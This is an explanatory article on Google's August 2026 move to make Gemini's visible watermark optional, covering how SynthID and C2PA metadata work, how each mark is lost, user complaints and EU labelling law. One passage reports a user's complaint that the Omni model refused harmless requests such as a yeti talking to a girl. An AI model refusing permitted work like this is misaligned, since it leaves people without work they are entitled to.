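# Google's August 2026 decision to make Gemini's visible AI watermark optional

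## How Google marks AI images: the visible sparkle, SynthID and signed metadata

On 14 August 2026 Google announced a setting that lets people who make images, videos and music with Gemini, its AI assistant, choose whether to include the visible watermark that identifies the results as AI-made. An invisible watermark named SynthID and a signed record of origin in the C2PA format "will always stay embedded in the background", according to the Google post that Android Authority reproduced.

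The visible watermark is a small Gemini star, usually called the sparkle, in the bottom-right corner of an image or video. Josh Woodward, the Google vice president responsible for Gemini, said in a post quoted by Thurrott that the new setting covers images from Nano Banana, videos from Omni and songs from Lyria. Tom's Guide's *Google Gemini just made it easy to remove watermarks from AI images* notes that Flow, an AI filmmaking tool that uses Google's video models, gets the same option. Gizmodo objected that the change would help spread AI slop, a pejorative term for low-quality AI-generated content produced in bulk. The effect of losing the sparkle depends largely on what the two hidden marks can do without it.

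Viewers can see the sparkle without any special tools, but it takes up only a small patch in a known corner, so cropping or a little retouching removes it. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel et al., 2025), Google DeepMind's paper on its invisible watermark, calls visible watermarks "ineffective in the age of deep learning", citing 2017 research on removing them automatically. That judgement fits people who want to hide where an image came from better than it fits people who post a picture unchanged and don't mean to deceive anyone. When a picture is posted unchanged, the sparkle remains visible to everyone who looks at it.

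### SynthID: a signal in the pixels

Google DeepMind, the company's AI research laboratory, announced SynthID on 29 August 2023. According to PPC Land, a digital advertising news site, the first release was a beta for a limited set of customers who used Imagen, an earlier Google image model, through the cloud service Vertex AI. Google has since extended the system to video, sound and text.

Google's count of items marked with SynthID has risen steeply. *SynthID Detector*, a Google blog post from May 2025, put it at over 10 billion, and *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* (Kohli and Richardson, 2025) put it at over 20 billion that November. By May 2026 it had passed 100 billion images and videos. The latest official count, reported on 7 October in *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio* (Constantin, 2026), is more than 180 billion images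 and videos plus 240,000 years of audio. These figures are only roughly comparable because the unit keeps changing. Google's 2025 posts count "pieces of content", while Gowal and colleagues count ten billion "images and video frames", and a ten-second clip contains a few hundred frames.

SynthID's detector looks for a signal that Google deliberately put in the image. Some AI detectors instead estimate whether a machine made a picture by looking for statistical traces that the generator happened to leave. A positive SynthID result also identifies the source, which those detectors usually cannot do. However, SynthID's detector cannot recognize images from AI systems that do not use SynthID, because they don't contain the signal.

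After the image model finishes a picture, a separate neural network, the encoder, adds the mark by making a nearly identical copy with slight changes spread through the pixels. Another network, the decoder, can later take any image and return a score for how likely it is to contain the mark. It doesn't need the unmarked original or the prompt behind the picture.

Other researchers build the watermark into the generation process, which can avoid any loss of quality. Gowal and colleagues decided against this, mostly for practical reasons. Such a watermark depends on the model that makes the image, and Google replaces its models often, so it would soon have had to run many detectors at once. With a separate encoder, one scheme can serve all current and future Google models, and engineers can debug it, update it or switch it off without changing the models. But SynthID always alters the finished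 image slightly, and the extra step takes time, which the team aimed to keep to a single-digit percentage of generation time.

What makes the signal last is the way the engineers train the two networks. Write x for an image, f for the encoder, g for the decoder and τ for a random edit such as a crop. The training then looks for the f and g that

minimise the average of ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), +1) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), −1), subject to d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε.

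Here ℓ is a penalty for a wrong answer, d measures how different two images look to a person, and ε is the largest difference the designers will accept. During training, the encoder marks an image, a random edit crops, shrinks or compresses the marked copy, and the decoder scores the result. An unmarked image goes through the same kind of edit so that the decoder does not learn to treat traces of compression as a watermark. Missed marks and false alarms both count as errors. The training adjusts both networks to reduce these errors, then repeats the cycle with other images and edits.

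Training changes the encoder along with the decoder. If a pattern sat in one corner, every crop that removed that corner would produce an error, and training would push the encoder away from the pattern. Patterns made of fine detail that compression removes fail for the same reason. The remaining patterns are ones the decoder can still detect in a smaller, lower-quality or partial copy.

This works only for edits that resemble the ones used in training. Gowal and colleagues hand-picked 30 basic edits that anyone with a phone or a social media app can make, such as rotations, flips, brightness changes, photo filters and text laid over the picture. They set the strength of each so that human raters still found the result to be of reasonable quality and substantially the same picture. They complain that earlier work on some watermarks left out easy cases such as flips and small rotations. A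 slight tilt can be harder for a neural network to handle than a quarter turn.

#### What invisibility costs

A stronger signal survives more damage to the image but is also easier to see. The signal must also carry what the paper calls the payload, a string of bits that can identify, for instance, which partner company's system made the image. Durability, invisibility and payload size compete with one another. SynthID-O, the version Google offers to partners, fits 136 bits into a 512-by-512-pixel image. Detection does not depend on reading those bits, so a damaged image can register as marked even when the payload can't be recovered.

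In Google's comparison, StegaStamp, an academic watermark from 2020, withstood noise and compression as well as SynthID-O did, but it left more visible flaws than any other method tested.

Formulas for image similarity miss flaws that people notice at once, so the engineers had people judge the images. Team members viewed the original and the marked copy side by side, could zoom in, and tried to pick out the marked one. The goal was for them to be right 40 to 60 percent of the time, about the same as guessing. Outside raters had the more realistic task of viewing one image at a time and reporting any flaws. For each watermarking method, the team collected 5,000 ratings of marked images and 5,000 of unmarked ones, and discarded ratings from people who missed too many planted defects. SynthID-O added the fewest visible flaws. The tests used the partner version, though, and Gemini may run a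 different encoder.

Some images have too little detail to hide a watermark easily. Gowal and colleagues list logos in a few flat colours, slow gradients, pixel art and black-and-white images among the difficult cases, and describe the option of leaving nearly uniform images unmarked. Google's help page for Gemini users, *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, gives "not enough details to watermark" as one reason a check can be inconclusive, and very small edits as another. The promise that SynthID will "always" stay embedded therefore looks slightly too strong. If the sparkle is switched off, a plain logo from Gemini may be identifiable only by its C2PA metadata.

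The watermark pattern depends on the image, and the training penalises patterns that would still be detectable if someone copied them from one image to another. This is meant to make it harder to pass off a real photograph as AI-made. Google can improve the decoder at any time, but it cannot re-mark images that have already left its servers, so any weakness in an old encoder remains in every image that encoder marked.

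### Why the detector needs a threshold

The decoder outputs a score, and someone has to decide how high it must be for an image to count as marked. Any cut-off will misclassify some images.

Suppose a watermark consists of 64 bits, each a 0 or a 1. This is a generic example, not a description of SynthID's design. The detector reads 64 bits from an image, compares them with the expected pattern and reports a watermark if 52 or more match.

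An unmarked image contains no watermark, so each bit has a ½ chance of matching. On average, 64 × ½ = 32 bits will match. The standard deviation, which measures how far results typically stray from the average, is √(64 × ½ × ½) = 4, so a count of 52 is five standard deviations above the average. The exact false-positive rate is the number of ways to match at least 52 of the 64 bits, divided by the 2⁶⁴ possible patterns. This is about 0.00000023, or one in 4.4 million unmarked images.

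Even that low error rate matters when the detector runs on the whole web, because it would mistakenly flag about 230 of every billion unmarked images. Raising the threshold reduces these errors, but it also makes the detector miss more real watermarks that editing has damaged. Suppose heavy cropping and compression leave each bit of a marked image with an independent 85 percent chance of being correct. The average number of correct bits then falls from 64 to about 54, which is close to the cut-off.

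| Matching bits required | False-positive rate | False alarms per billion unmarked images | Marked images missed after the heavy edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 of 64 | 1 in 26,000 | about 39,000 | 1% |
| 52 of 64 | 1 in 4.4 million | about 230 | 15% |
| 56 of 64 | 1 in 3.6 billion | fewer than 1 | 64% |

Lowering the detection threshold by four bits lets the detector find most of the damaged watermarks but makes false alarms roughly 170 times as common. Raising it by four bits nearly eliminates false alarms, but the detector then misses nearly two in three of the edited images. The right setting depends on the purpose. A newsroom that might accuse a photographer of faking a picture has reason to want a high threshold, whereas a researcher counting AI images might accept some errors in both directions.

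Real watermarks are less tidy than coin tosses. Gowal and colleagues warn that the bits a neural decoder reads from unmarked images do not behave like fair coins, so a false-positive rate worked out as above can be badly wrong. They measure instead. The team sets aside a collection of images known to be unmarked, runs the decoder on all of them and keeps the scores. When a new image comes in, the system counts how many of those unmarked images scored at least as high, and computes

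p = (1 + that count) / (1 + the size of the collection).

If the collection has 9,999 unmarked images and four of them score as high as the new one, p is 5/10,000, or 0.05 percent. If the system reports a watermark only when p is at most 0.1 percent, it will flag no more than 0.1 percent of unmarked images, without any assumption about coins. This guarantee depends on the collection resembling the images people submit. Engineers can update the collection when the mix of submitted images changes, which is much easier than retraining a network.

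The same method also works in reverse, by testing whether a new image scores too low to belong to a collection of marked images. When both tests are used, the system can also return an undecided result. Google has offered users something similar for years. An earlier Google DeepMind product page described three confidence levels for SynthID results in images, and the current help page allows for cases where the origin "isn't clear".

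In the developers' own benchmark, with the false-positive rate fixed at 0.1 percent, SynthID-O's decoder found the mark in 99.72 percent of images after the harshest versions of the 30 edits. When the team combined several edits at full strength, SynthID-O's dedicated detection score caught 98 percent of marked images, compared with about 92 percent for counting matching payload bits. A false-positive rate of 0.1 percent suits a laboratory comparison but is far too high for scanning the web, where it would produce a million false alarms for every billion unmarked images.

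### C2PA metadata: a signed record in the file

C2PA metadata is a record stored in the image file alongside the pixels, which it does not alter. It is similar to the date and camera model stored with an ordinary photograph, except that a cryptographic signature protects it. The name comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry body whose steering committee includes Google. The coalition publishes the format as an open standard and prefers to call it Content Credentials in public communications.

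According to C2PA's explainer, the software that creates an image starts this record with a list of statements about where the image came from, what has changed since and with which tools. If an AI system did any of the work, a field named digitalSourceType records that. The record can also include the creator's identity, but the core standard does not require it, partly to protect privacy.

The software then stores a cryptographic hash of the picture in the record, which ties the record to that picture. A hash is a short string of data that a fixed formula computes from a longer one. SHA2-256, a formula that C2PA uses, always gives 256 bits, however large the file, and changing a single pixel gives an entirely different result. Finding another picture with the same hash is practically impossible, so if someone moves the record to a different image, a check will show that the hash doesn't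 match.

The software then signs the whole bundle with a private key, a secret number that only the signer holds. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but that key can't be used to create one. A digital certificate connects the key to an organisation, in Gemini's case Google. Without the signature, a forger could hide an edit to the picture by computing a new hash and writing it into the record.

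To check a file, a program recomputes its hash and compares the result with the stored one, then tests the signature and looks up the signer on a list of trusted organisations. Docs.rs' *c2pa 0.80.2*, the documentation for a software library that does this, distinguishes three results. A record is "invalid" if the program cannot interpret it or it breaks the format's basic rules. It is "valid" if its structure and cryptography pass the checks, and "trusted" if the signer's certificate also leads back to an authority on the trust list.

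A record can be valid without being trusted. Someone could generate a picture, write a record that presents it as a camera photograph, and sign it with a home-made certificate. The hash would match and the signature would verify. Only checking the signer against the trust list would expose the forgery. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, therefore bases trust on the signer's identity. Even a trusted record guarantees only that a known organisation made these statements about this file and that nobody has altered them since, so the picture can still mislead.

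A program that supports the C2PA standard can edit an image without breaking its record, because it adds a signed entry for its own changes and keeps the earlier history. If it combines several pictures, it lists each as an ingredient, along with that picture's own record. If a program without C2PA support crops the image and leaves the old record in place, the stored hash no longer matches the pixels. Gemini's checker then reports the credentials as invalid. Google's help page lists improper modification as one of the common causes of this result.

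Google began adding this record to Gemini's images in the week of 20 November 2025, when it launched Nano Banana Pro, a more powerful version of its image model. Kohli and Richardson said the record would be added to images from the Gemini app, Vertex AI and Google Ads, with more products to follow. SynthID was more than two years old by then, so many older Google images have the invisible watermark but no signed record.

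#### How the record gets lost

The record disappears more often than it breaks. A screenshot copies only the pixels on the screen into a new file. Re-saving an image in a program without C2PA support can also drop the record, because the program writes a new file from the pixels and leaves out the parts it didn't use. Many people lose the record just by uploading an image, because some platforms strip metadata. Gowal and colleagues remark that metadata is often lost by accident and is trivial to remove on purpose.

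A missing record is harder to interpret than a broken one. An invalid result shows that the file had a record and that something happened to it, while a file with no record looks like the great majority of images, which never had one. C2PA's own answer to whether people should distrust media without Content Credentials is "maybe".

The standard has a partial remedy for when a platform strips the record from a file. A creator can keep a copy of the record online and either put an invisible watermark in the picture that links to it or store a fingerprint, a compact description that lets a database recognise the picture. A checker can then still find the record. This does not help someone who checks an image in Gemini, which does not support records stored apart from the file, according to Google's help page.

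SynthID and C2PA metadata fail under different conditions. The C2PA hash stops matching after even the smallest change to the picture, so it makes tampering evident. SynthID's signal survives most small changes, so it is useful after a screenshot, but it carries very little information and no record of edits. This design also means that Google's new setting preserves the signed record better than earlier ways of removing the sparkle. Painting over the sparkle in an ordinary editor changes the pixels after Google has signed the record, which breaks or loses it. When the sparkle is turned off in the settings, the image never contains it, so the signed record matches the file from the start.

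The two hidden marks also differ in who can read them. Anyone can write a program that checks C2PA metadata, and Google offers a free library for this, Credentio, according to tbreak. Google shares SynthID's decoder only with its partners. Restricting it makes the mark harder to remove, because someone with a copy could alter an image little by little, checking the score until it dropped below the threshold. The public therefore has to rely on checking services that Google or a partner runs. Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* lists Gemini, Search, Chrome and a separate website, SynthID Detector, which Google opened to everyone in October 2026. A viewer who has no reason to suspect an image won't use any of these services, so the sparkle is the only mark they will notice.

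| Mark | Who can read it | Tool needed | Ordinary handling that destroys it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible watermark (the sparkle) | Anyone who sees the image and recognises the star | None | Cropping the corner, retouching |
| SynthID | Anyone who submits the file to a checking service | Gemini, Search, Chrome, SynthID Detector or a partner's checker | Usually none; many edits on top of one another can erase it, and very plain images may never have had it |
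| C2PA metadata | Anyone with software that supports the standard | Any C2PA checker, including Gemini's | Screenshots, re-saving in a program without C2PA support, uploading to a platform that strips metadata |

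## May 2025 to July 2026: Google adds the visible mark and users ask for its removal

The sparkle came much later than SynthID, Google's invisible watermark. On 30 April 2025, twenty months after SynthID's launch, Google began letting people edit their own photographs in the Gemini app by typing the changes they wanted. Its announcement, *Upload and edit your images directly in the Gemini app*, mentioned that Google was "currently experimenting with adding a visible watermark on all images generated by Gemini", but gave no reason.

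The new editor is itself a fairly good reason to label images. Previously, when someone asked Gemini to alter a picture, it generated a new one. 9to5Google's *Gemini app image editing is more widely rolling out* (2025) showed an example in which the old method changed both the dog and the background, while the new one turned the grass blue and left the dog, trees and sky the same. An edit that preserves the rest of the picture passes much more easily for an untouched photograph. The technology news site BGR welcomed the experiment, though its writer would have preferred a visible mark that nobody could remove.

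The first mark in the app was the letters "ai" in a pill-shaped box. 9to5Google (2025) described it at the bottom right of Google's example image and found it again a week later, when the editor reached more accounts in the United States. The later star mark may have started in AI Studio, Google's website for developers to try its models. In *Generated watermarks*, an undated forum thread about Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model behind the April editor, Kingston wrote that AI Studio images should have a visible mark according to Google's documentation, but that Kingston's own images had none. A reply, apparently from a Google employee, described the mark as a star-like shape in the lower-right corner. By November 2025 Google was calling the mark on Gemini images "the Gemini sparkle", so the star probably replaced the letters at some point in the six months after May.

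Videos came next. On 30 May 2025, as more subscribers got access to Veo 3, then Google's newest video model, the company began putting a visible watermark on all videos except those that members of its Ultra plan made in Flow. Google's *We're bringing Veo 3 to more countries* (2025) describes the mark as "an additional step to help people identify AI-generated content". A reporter for Business Today (2025) found it "very subtle and easy to miss". According to Google's *Flow Help Centre*, the mark told viewers that the video was made with Veo, so they had to know what Veo was for the mark to help them.

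By the end of the summer, the visible watermark had gone from an experiment to a standard feature of Gemini images. On 26 August 2025 Google released the image model soon known as Nano Banana. Sharon and Brichtova (2025) wrote in *Image editing in Gemini just got a major upgrade* that all images created or edited in the Gemini app carried a visible watermark as well as SynthID, "to clearly show they are AI-generated".

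The words "or edited" made the rule broad. Sharon and Brichtova suggest trying a 1960s beehive haircut on a photo of yourself, or combining a picture of you with one of your dog. The result gets the same mark as a scene generated entirely by Gemini, so a viewer who notices the mark learns that Google's AI worked on the picture, but not whether it changed a hairstyle or generated the whole scene.

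### Who got images without the mark

Google stated its rules most clearly on 20 November 2025, when it launched Nano Banana Pro. *Introducing Nano Banana Pro* said Google would keep the sparkle on images from free users and Pro subscribers, "to make images even more easy to detect as Google AI-generated". Google would remove it for Ultra subscribers and in AI Studio, citing "the need for a clean visual canvas for professional work". BGR's *Google Launches Nano Banana Pro AI Image Generator* reported the same difference between Ultra and the lower plans.

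The statement does not mention Google's Plus plan, although the same post lists Plus among the plans with higher image quotas. The post also has no watermark rule for businesses, which could use the model through Vertex AI.

| Output | Visible mark | No visible mark |
|---|---|---|
| Videos, from 30 May 2025 | Everyone else, including Ultra members working outside Flow | Ultra members working in Flow |
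| Images in the Gemini app, from 26 August 2025 | All users | No exemption announced |
| Images, from 20 November 2025 | Free and Pro users | Ultra subscribers; AI Studio |

These exemptions fit poorly with the purpose Google gave for the mark, because viewers need the label just as much when an image's maker has an expensive subscription. Google said the exemptions were for the needs of professionals, but a professional's picture of an event that never took place can mislead people as effectively as an amateur's. Ultra's price, $249.99 a month in June 2025 according to Business Today, might deter people who want to flood a platform with junk, but Google did not give that as a reason. From November 2025, a missing sparkle was therefore poor evidence that an image had not come from Google, even if nobody had tampered with it.

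On the same day, Google also began letting people check an uploaded image for SynthID in the Gemini app, at first only by asking in English. Kohli and Richardson promised video checks "soon". Ultra members had been making videos without a visible mark in Flow since May, when only early testers could use SynthID Detector. For almost six months at least, ordinary viewers of those videos had no visible label and no public Google tool to check them with.

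In March 2026 some Ultra subscribers found the mark on their videos, although their plan advertised videos without one. PiunikaWeb, a site that covers software faults, reported that several subscribers from more than one region had complained on Google's support forums that a Veo watermark had suddenly appeared on everything they made.

The only explanation came from a "Product Expert", a title Google gives to volunteers who answer questions on its forums. The expert blamed a fault that followed platform changes on 5 March. Google was merging Flow with two of its image tools, ImageFX and Whisk, and when the combined system couldn't confirm that an account belonged to an Ultra subscriber, it applied the Pro rules and added the mark. The expert suggested typing @ in a new Flow project to see whether earlier images appeared in the list. If they didn't, the account had probably failed to synchronise.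 As a workaround, the expert proposed using a personal Gmail account with a confirmed adult age and turning off any VPN, which hides the user's location.

If that account is right, the system added the mark by default and left it off only after verifying, each time, that the user was entitled to have it removed. That is a sensible default for a safety label, since a fault then produces too many marks instead of too few, but it is maddening for someone who pays $250 a month to avoid them.

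The expert's second theory was that Google was marking all videos from users in the European Union and the United Kingdom because of the EU's AI Act. This theory is weaker than the first, because the United Kingdom has left the EU and Google's November statement contains no regional exception. PiunikaWeb's report includes no confirmation of either theory from Google. But four months later, the head of Gemini cited differences between national rules as a reason for caution about removing the mark.

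### What the mark did to people's work

Some users had a technical problem with the star watermark because they were feeding Gemini's images back into Google's own tools.

In *Regression*, a post on Google's forum for AI developers, Lashari described two ways of working that the star had broken. The first was image-to-image generation, in which a user gives the model a picture and asks for a new one based on it, such as a wider view of the same scene. The second was making a video from still frames in Flow, where the user supplies a picture for the start or end of a clip, or both, and the video model generates the movement.

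In both cases the star is part of the input image. Nothing in the pixels distinguishes it from a lamp or a sign on a wall, so the model can treat it as an object in the scene. Lashari reported that this happened in Flow, where the star persisted, moved or warped from frame to frame. Cropping the finished video won't reliably remove the star, because it may have moved out of the corner. The user has to remove it from each still image before using the image.

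Lashari said that SynthID had caused no such trouble and that images from these models had carried only invisible marks until a recent change.

Judging by the replies, the exemption for AI Studio that Google promised in November seems to have covered only paying developers, at least for a while. When a forum member asked for the exact prompt, another user answered that the prompt was irrelevant because every image got the mark. A later reply blamed AI Studio and said that linking a paid API key, a code that lets Google bill a developer for using its models, would remove the mark. The exemption also gave people a way to get images without the mark if they had no Ultra subscription.

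The same argument spread to video after Google launched Omni in May 2026. Google offered the model to Plus, Pro and Ultra subscribers in the Gemini app and Flow, according to its *100 things we announced at I/O 2026* (2026). In *Omni cannot be used as a tool for production of any kind*, an undated post on the developer forum, a user wrote that the visible logo ruled out every use "from an instagram post to a feature film". The user did not object to the invisible watermark and asked why it was not enough.

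The post exaggerates, since people can still share a clip with a small logo on Instagram. The objection is stronger for paid work, because a client who commissions an advertisement is unlikely to accept another company's logo in the corner. The user had considered composing each shot so that the edge with the logo could be cropped out, but found it hard to get Omni to follow that framing. In the same post, the user also complained that Omni refused harmless requests, including one for a yeti talking to a girl on a busy pavement.

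These posts are good evidence of the problems the mark caused, but they can't show how many people it bothered, because people whose videos are fine rarely write to a support forum about them.

### What other companies did

Users who disliked the star could point to competitors without a visible watermark. On 24 July, Android Authority's *Google might soon let you skip the Gemini watermark* (2026) reported that ChatGPT no longer used one, and that the image generator Midjourney and platforms built on the Stable Diffusion model had none. The article said that removing the star from Gemini made "perfect sense" because Google's own AI Studio had also stopped adding a visible mark to images.

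The phrase "no longer" somewhat overstates ChatGPT's past use of visible marks. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has moved toward putting a visible mark on still images at least twice. *OpenAI is adding new watermarks to DALL-E 3*, a news report from February 2024, described plans to add C2PA metadata and a visible "CR" symbol in the top-left corner to images from DALL-E 3, the generator ChatGPT used at the time.

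The second attempt began in spring 2025, a few weeks before Google's own experiment. On 2 April the researcher Tibor Blaho reported signs of a watermark for ChatGPT's new image generator. According to Cyber Daily's *OpenAI may be trialling watermarks on its AI images* (2025), the web app contained a reference to a "watermarked asset pointer" and an option to save an image without the watermark. Blaho later found similar traces in the Android app and thought the mark would most likely apply only to free users. BGR's *ChatGPT is reportedly testing image watermarks, but only on free accounts* (2025) noted that OpenAI had announced nothing. Some months later, Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT is testing watermarks on AI-generated images* reported a line in a test version of the Android app that read "image-gen-watermark-for-free".

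OpenAI was therefore considering the same policy Google adopted, which puts a visible mark only on images made by users who don't pay. These reports don't show that the policy ever became standard.

By May 2026 OpenAI had put its effort into hidden marks. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) announced that images from ChatGPT would carry Google's SynthID, under a partnership between the two companies, as well as the C2PA metadata OpenAI had been adding since 2024. The only visible watermarks it mentioned were those on videos from Sora, OpenAI's video generator. This supports Android Authority's report about ChatGPT's images. It must also have made the star harder for Google to defend to its users, because ChatGPT's images now had the same two kinds of hidden mark as Gemini's but no visible one.

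There is less evidence about Midjourney. The IPTC, a standards body for the news media, announced that Midjourney had signed up to use its "Digital Source Type" label, the field that C2PA records also use to identify AI-made images. This shows that Midjourney had accepted a hidden label, but Android Authority is the only source for the claim that it had no visible one.

As for AI Studio, Google's November statement backs up the report, with the qualification about paid keys from the developer forum.

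Android Authority's list left out companies that were more favourable to visible marks. Microsoft lets users of its Microsoft 365 office software add a watermark to AI-made images and videos. Its example has the icon of Copilot, the company's AI assistant, in the bottom-right corner, the same place as Google's star. Microsoft also has a sound version for audio summaries of Word documents. Adobe, which makes Photoshop, leaves it to users to add visible watermarks and gives them instructions. But it also described "a growing industry shift" away from relying on metadata alone and towards labels that consumers can recognise, a trend Google was about to move against.

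However, both companies leave it to users to add a visible mark, while Google required one on images made by free and Pro users. By July 2026, a compulsory visible mark had become unusual among the image generators that competed most directly with Gemini. Google had a commercial reason to drop the requirement, regardless of the mark's value to viewers.

### July 2026: the request reaches the top ten

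On 8 July 2026 Josh Woodward, the head of Gemini, asked people on X what they were surprised the app still couldn't do well and what Google "should have fixed a long time ago". 9to5Google's *Google asks for Gemini app feedback & details top 10 requests* reported more than 1,400 replies within twelve hours. Woodward published a ranked list of the ten main requests the next day, when the total was above 1,700, according to Android Authority's *Google asked what Gemini still gets wrong, and users didn't hold back* (2026).

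"Remove watermarks from Nano Banana" came sixth on the list. More reliable connections to Google's office apps came first, and better ways to organise chats also ranked above it, while voice dictation and the scrolling bugs in the mobile app ranked below. The list gives ranks but no counts, so sixth place could mean hundreds of replies or a few dozen. It is still better evidence than the forum threads that the irritation was widespread among Gemini's keener users. Woodward was not asking the people who only see Gemini's images in their feeds, for whom Google had introduced the mark.

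Woodward made no commitment on the watermark. He wrote that the team would "chat about this later today to see where we can make adjustments", while dealing with AI rules that differ from one country to another. He answered most of the other requests more directly. He replied "On it" to people who wanted to edit old messages, and told those who wanted looser limits on images of celebrities that Google planned to keep the limits as they were. The celebrity limits and the watermark are both safeguards against deceptive images, but Google declined to loosen the limits while remaining open to changing the watermark.

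On 24 July, Android Authority reported that version 17.43.11 of the Google app for Android contained an unfinished option named "Watermark settings", which suggested that Google was leaning towards making the mark optional. The finding came from a teardown, a search of an app's installation file for features that its makers haven't switched on yet. The option was in the menu where users change accounts, next to Gemini's existing settings. A second reference connected it with "Robin", Google's internal codename for Gemini.

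Android Authority warned that code of this kind sometimes never reaches the public. The site expected the option to affect only the star, not SynthID or C2PA metadata, but could not tell whether it would also remove the star from existing images. The timing does not prove that the poll caused the change. Google could have added a menu entry in two weeks, but it may equally have been working on the option before Woodward asked his question.

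## September 2025 to August 2026: laws on labelling AI images

On 24 July 2026, the day Android Authority reported the unfinished "Watermark settings" option, Google said it would sign a European code of practice on marking AI content. In *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*, Massin (2026), who heads Google's government affairs for the EU institutions, expressed the company's support but complained that a flood of "overlapping AI labels and legal disclosures" would make it harder for people to get clear context.

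Nine days later, new labelling laws took effect in the European Union and California. The laws required hidden marks but did not require Google to put a visible mark on every image. Several Asian countries had stricter rules.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act splits the job of marking AI content between providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Google is the provider of Gemini, regardless of where it is headquartered. The European Commission's FAQ page, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, defines a deployer as a person or body that uses an AI system for anything other than "personal, non-professional activities".

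Article 50, which has applied since 2 August 2026, gives the two groups different duties. Paragraph 2 of the official text, in the European Commission's *Article 50*, requires providers to mark synthetic images, video, sound and text in a "machine-readable format", so that it is possible to detect that AI made or altered them. The marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, allowing for cost and the state of the art. The paragraph does not require a visible mark.

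Paragraph 4, which covers visible labels, requires deployers to disclose that a deepfake image, recording or video is AI-made. Paragraph 5 requires them to do this clearly, no later than when someone first encounters the deepfake.

A picture counts as a deepfake if it closely resembles its subject, the subject exists or plausibly could, and the picture would falsely appear authentic. The second condition is wider than the everyday meaning of the word, so a photorealistic picture of a flood in an invented town might qualify. A cartoon of a prime minister would not count, because nobody would mistake it for a photograph. The Commission also lets deployers consider what their audience expects, so ordinary special effects in a film are unlikely to count. If a work is evidently artistic or satirical, the deployer still has to disclose the deepfake but can do so in a way that doesn't spoil the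 work.

So, on this reading of the Act, Google can meet its own duty with SynthID and C2PA metadata and let users turn the sparkle off. But paragraph 5 requires that "the information referred to in paragraphs 1 to 4" reach people in a "clear and distinguishable manner". That information includes the provider's mark in paragraph 2, so someone could argue that Google has to make its mark visible.

The argument is weak. Paragraph 2 requires a machine-readable mark but, unlike the paragraphs around it, doesn't require anyone to inform people of anything. The Commission also warns deployers that they can't simply rely on the provider's machine-readable mark, because viewers must be able to notice a disclosure without special tools. That warning would be unnecessary if providers already had to make their marks visible.

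Google's old policy exempted Ultra subscribers from the sparkle to accommodate professional work, whereas the AI Act requires professionals to label their deepfakes but doesn't require this of private users. Both were in force from 2 to 14 August 2026, so a realistic fake from an ordinary Gemini account usually carried the sparkle even when the law didn't require its maker to label it. The media watermark setting then made the sparkle optional for these accounts.

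The marking duty doesn't apply to tools that assist with standard editing or that don't substantially change the user's input. Google has made little use of this exemption in the Gemini app, where its policy is to mark edited images too.

#### Deadlines and fines

Providers of systems that were on the EU market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to meet the marking duty. This grace period did not apply to deployers, so from 2 August a company had to label its deepfakes even if its tool did not yet mark them. Nobody has to label content from before that date. The extra four months probably mattered little for Gemini's images, which already had both hidden marks.

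Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover. The percentage is the larger figure for Google, whose turnover is many times the €500 million at which the two are equal. National market surveillance authorities handle most enforcement, but the Commission's AI Office has jurisdiction where one company provides both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, as Google appears to do with Gemini.

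### The Code of Practice

Article 50 specifies what marks must achieve but gives very little detail on how. The Code of Practice supplies the methods. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), dated 10 June, calls the Code voluntary. Article 50 binds companies whether or not they sign the Code.

Section 1 of the Code applies to providers. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), it is based on the view that no single marking method is reliable enough, and in most cases it requires at least two. For an image, these are signed, time-stamped metadata and an imperceptible watermark, a combination Google already used. The word "imperceptible" is further evidence that the EU does not expect the provider's mark to be visible. As an optional third layer, providers can store fingerprints of their output or log what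 their systems generate.

Signatories must also let people check files for their marks, generally free of charge and without keeping the files. The marks must survive ordinary handling, such as cropping and recompression, as well as deliberate attempts to remove them. By 2 February 2027 providers must make their watermark detection work with other companies' tools, for example through a standard interface or a shared detection service. Google has a head start on this, as Massin lists Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI as partners in Google's effort to spread SynthID.

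The Code encourages providers to offer users a visible label but does not require it. Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) explains that the Code uses "will" for mandatory measures, "encouraged" for recommended ones and "may" for optional ones. Tools that let deployers add visible watermarks are "encouraged". The law firm gives the example of a shop that makes an advertising campaign with another company's AI and should be able to label it with that company's tools. Google's setting roughly follows the recommendation, since a user can leave the sparkle on.

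But the sparkle would not satisfy Section 2 of the Code, which calls for deployers to use an EU icon or an equivalent label. Wilson Sonsini reports that an equivalent label must contain the capital letters "AI" and be noticeable at once, without a click. In a video, it must appear at the start and at regular intervals. The sparkle has no letters, so a company that signed Section 2 and posted a deepfake with the sparkle switched on would still need to add another label. Google's August change therefore did not take away a label that professional users could have used to comply with Section 2.

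The European Commission's (2026) list of signatories, updated on 18 November, has 266 organisations, with 103 under Section 1 and 219 under Section 2. Google is listed under Section 1, along with OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic. Midjourney, a competitor without a visible mark, is not on the list.

Lawyers differ on how much signing the Code protects a company. Wilson Sonsini says that compliance with the Code creates a presumption of compliance with the Act. Slaughter and May warned that signing guarantees nothing, but it wrote that before the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged the Code adequate. Companies that don't sign have to prove by other means that their methods are good enough, and the Commission says they may receive more requests for information.

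### Anthropic marks Claude's output

On 14 August, the same day Google announced the setting, another signatory, Anthropic, announced in *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) that future versions of its AI model, Claude, would produce text with an invisible watermark. Anthropic said it was doing this to comply with the AI Act.

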